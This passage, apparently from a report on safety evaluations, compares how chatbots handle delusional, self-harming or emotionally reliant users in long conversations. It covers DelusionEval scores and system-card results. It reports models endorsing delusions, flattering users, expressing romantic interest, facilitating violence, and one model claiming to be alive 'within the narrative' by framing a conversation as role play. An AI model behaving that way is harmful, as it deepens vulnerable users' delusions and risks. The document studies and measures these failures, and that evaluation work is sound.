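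A failure rate of at least a third is compatible with October's figure of "over 95%" because the two tests used different conversations. OpenAI built the May test around cases in which earlier messages change the meaning of a later one, much as in Peart and colleagues' scattered version. A single score for "long conversations" is therefore a poor guide to other kinds of long conversation.

### DelusionEval

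*DelusionEval* is the most detailed independent test built from real conversations with people who reported delusions. Moore and colleagues selected 677 stretches of conversation, 589 of them unique, from the logs of 18 users. They chose each stretch because the original chatbot had shown one of 16 behaviors in it. The codes for these behaviors come from their earlier study of chat logs and fall into five groups: sycophancy, delusional content, attachment or romance, facilitating harm, and discouraging harm.

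The paper describes the test as 12,591 turns in one place and 12,591 messages from users in another. The 677 stretches average 18.6 messages each, for a total of almost exactly 12,591, so the figure probably counts messages from both sides. If so, each model wrote roughly 6,300 replies.

The team tested 16 models from five companies, including two models at two levels of reasoning effort each. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 graded every reply. The table shows four of the 16 behaviors for some of the models.

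| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Facilitates violence | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 0.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 6.0% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 35.2% | 3.2% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 4.6% | 37.4% |
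| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 50.0% | 9.3% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 51.2% | 11.4% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 14.9% | 37.4% |
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 90.8% | 14.6% | 28.0% |

GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions did best overall, and Grok 4.20 was worst on most of the harmful behaviors. But the ranking depends on the behavior. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, seldom endorsed a delusion but also almost never discouraged self-harm. A model could get both results by engaging little with what the user says, so a test that counts only harmful replies can give a good score to an unhelpful model.

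Newer models were not reliably better. The share of replies endorsing a delusion rose from 18.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to 36.7% for GPT-4o, then fell to 1.2% for GPT-5.4. Among Google's models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro (32.1% against 59.8%), but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the older Flash-Lite (61.9% against 47.7%). Larger models were not reliably better either. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

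More reasoning before each reply made little difference. Qwen's larger model writes out its reasoning, and the team found that it often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role play. In one conversation, which the user may not have thought of as a story, it wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love.

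Longer histories made GPT-5.4 less likely to discourage self-harm and more likely to produce delusional content. The team ran this part of the test only on GPT-5.4, so the results don't show whether a weaker model such as Grok would get even worse with longer histories or was already as bad as it would get. The cost of the repeated runs may be one reason. The whole evaluation cost about $3,500, more than half of it for GPT-5.4. A developer could easily afford that to test a model before release.

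The rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the team chose stretches of conversation in which a chatbot had already shown the behavior being measured. The self-harm score also appears to count every reply in a stretch, including replies to messages that may not have called for discouragement, so even an ideal model might not reach 100%. GPT-5.1 agreed with most human raters on about 80% of labels in earlier checks. It might score OpenAI's models too leniently, but the leniency would have to be extreme to explain the gap between 1.2% and 62.3%. OpenAI and Google both helped fund the research.

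With only 18 users, one unusual person could distort the results. The team therefore repeated its main comparisons between models 18 times, leaving out a different user each time, and the direction of every comparison stayed the same.

### Whether an old history is a fair test

*DelusionEval* tested new models by having them continue conversations that another chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had largely written. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a new model might never have reached that point on its own. GPT-5.4 might have questioned the user's theory in its second reply, and the user might have argued or stopped chatting.

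Testing with a fixed history could make a model look less safe or safer than it is. Models tend to continue patterns they find in the text, so 10 flattering replies from GPT-4o may draw flattery from a model that would not have started it. But a spiral already under way may be easier to recognize than one just beginning. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, became safer as the conversation with the simulated user Lee grew longer. A fixed history tests how well a model gets out of a spiral, and a model that does this well could still start spirals of its own.

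The test in *DelusionEval* is close to what some users experience. In October 2025 OpenAI said that it was rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so the safer model takes over with the other model's replies already in the context window. The same happens when a company retires a model and users reopen their old chats.

OpenAI uses a similar method. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the last reply. OpenAI says it can't fully reconstruct the original conditions, but reports that in earlier research the method could predict whether bad behavior would increase sharply after a release. This is some evidence that a history written by an older model can be used to detect a large change, at least in ordinary conversations.

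A team could also combine the two methods by replaying a real log up to turn 50 and then letting a simulated user continue. The model would start from a realistic problem, and its replies would affect what the simulated user says next.

### What the system cards of 2026 report

OpenAI's live tests use simulated users who try to draw out bad replies. The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) are the share of the chatbot's replies that did not break OpenAI's policies:

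| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant as largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant. That is fair for self-harm, but the share of self-harm replies that broke the rules was 8.7%, up from 2.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant. On emotional reliance, the share rose from 0.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 3.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI says this second increase was not statistically significant and that it saw no such increase in trials with real users.

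The mental health test is the most relevant one for delusions. When OpenAI introduced the category in October 2025, it covered isolated delusions, psychosis and mania. But three models in a row have scored 99.9% or more, so the test can no longer show which of two good models is better.

A reply can also follow the rules without helping the user. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that scores of this kind measure only whether the model broke a policy, while he cares most about whether the reply helped or harmed the user. Peart and colleagues' results support him. A chatbot that answers a question about pasta and ignores five signs of depression has probably broken no policy, but it has failed by the support workers' standard.

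Anthropic also uses simulated users, but it scores each conversation as a whole, and one bad reply is enough to fail it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, its policy experts write a persona with aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays the part. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 60% of the conversations about suicide and self-harm, and scored 99.3% on single messages about the same subject.

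Anthropic's 60% and OpenAI's 91.3% can't be compared directly. Suppose each conversation has ten replies and 91.3% of all replies are acceptable. If the failures are spread at random, about 40% of conversations will have no failures (0.913^10). If the failures are concentrated in as few conversations as possible, about 91% will have none. OpenAI's model could therefore be better or worse than Anthropic's by Anthropic's measure, and the users and rules also differ.

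The 60% score is for the model alone, as software developers get it. With the hidden instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, the score was 94%. Those instructions evidently raise the score a great deal, so another company that builds a companion app on the same model without them would get the weaker version. The app's score may also depend on the length of the conversation, because some models follow their opening instructions less closely as a conversation grows. Anthropic doesn't say how many turns the test conversations had.

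The margins of error are wide, at 14 points either way for the 60% score. If that is an ordinary 95% margin, the test used about 50 conversations. Anthropic's other recent models scored 54% to 69%, so their scores are too close to rank. In June 2026 Anthropic had reported some regressions in how its previous models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, handled suicide and self-harm, and had largely fixed them by changing the app's instructions.

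Anthropic's experts also read the transcripts, and their notes are more informative than the score. Fable 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, or agreed with users' fears about seeking help, though these replies always discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support. On other subjects, it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic says the model has room to improve at holding to a judgment throughout a long conversation, a year after OpenAI made its similar admission.

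Anthropic's older results show that single-turn tests can make models look safer than they are in longer conversations. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of clearly risky single requests and Claude Opus 4.5 to 98.6%. Peart and colleagues note that the same two models scored 56% and 86% in multi-turn conversations. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, likewise concluded that strong single-turn performance hides failures in multi-turn conversations when teenagers ask chatbots for support.

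OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, adds a test similar to Peart and colleagues' idea. It uses conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent is typically clear from the whole conversation but not from any single message. OpenAI ran the test with and without "safety context", which brings in warning signs from other conversations, and reports significant gains over its earlier models.

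The tests leave different gaps:

| Test | Covers delusions | Length of conversation | Uses other sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, simulated users | Yes | "Extended", no number given | None described |
| GPT-6 Astra, hidden intent | No, self-harm and violence | No number given | Yes, warning signs only |
| Claude Fable 5.1, simulated users | No, suicide and self-harm | No number given | None described |
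| *DelusionEval* | Yes | Up to 20 messages, or about 370 for GPT-5.4 | No |
| Peart and colleagues | Yes, psychosis | 21 turns | None described |

The mental health section of Anthropic's card covers suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. Readers interested in delusions can check the separate audit of the model's behavior in the same document. *DelusionEval* is an outside comparison that includes Google's models. In it, even Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.7.

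Only the Astra test uses information from other sessions, and that information consists of warnings. None of the five tests follows a user over weeks or examines what happens when ordinary memory carries a chatbot's pet name and a shared theory of the universe into a new session. Even with the 350 earlier messages that Moore and colleagues added for GPT-5.4, a history in *DelusionEval* is about 370 messages long, less than 4% of the length of Brooks's conversation.
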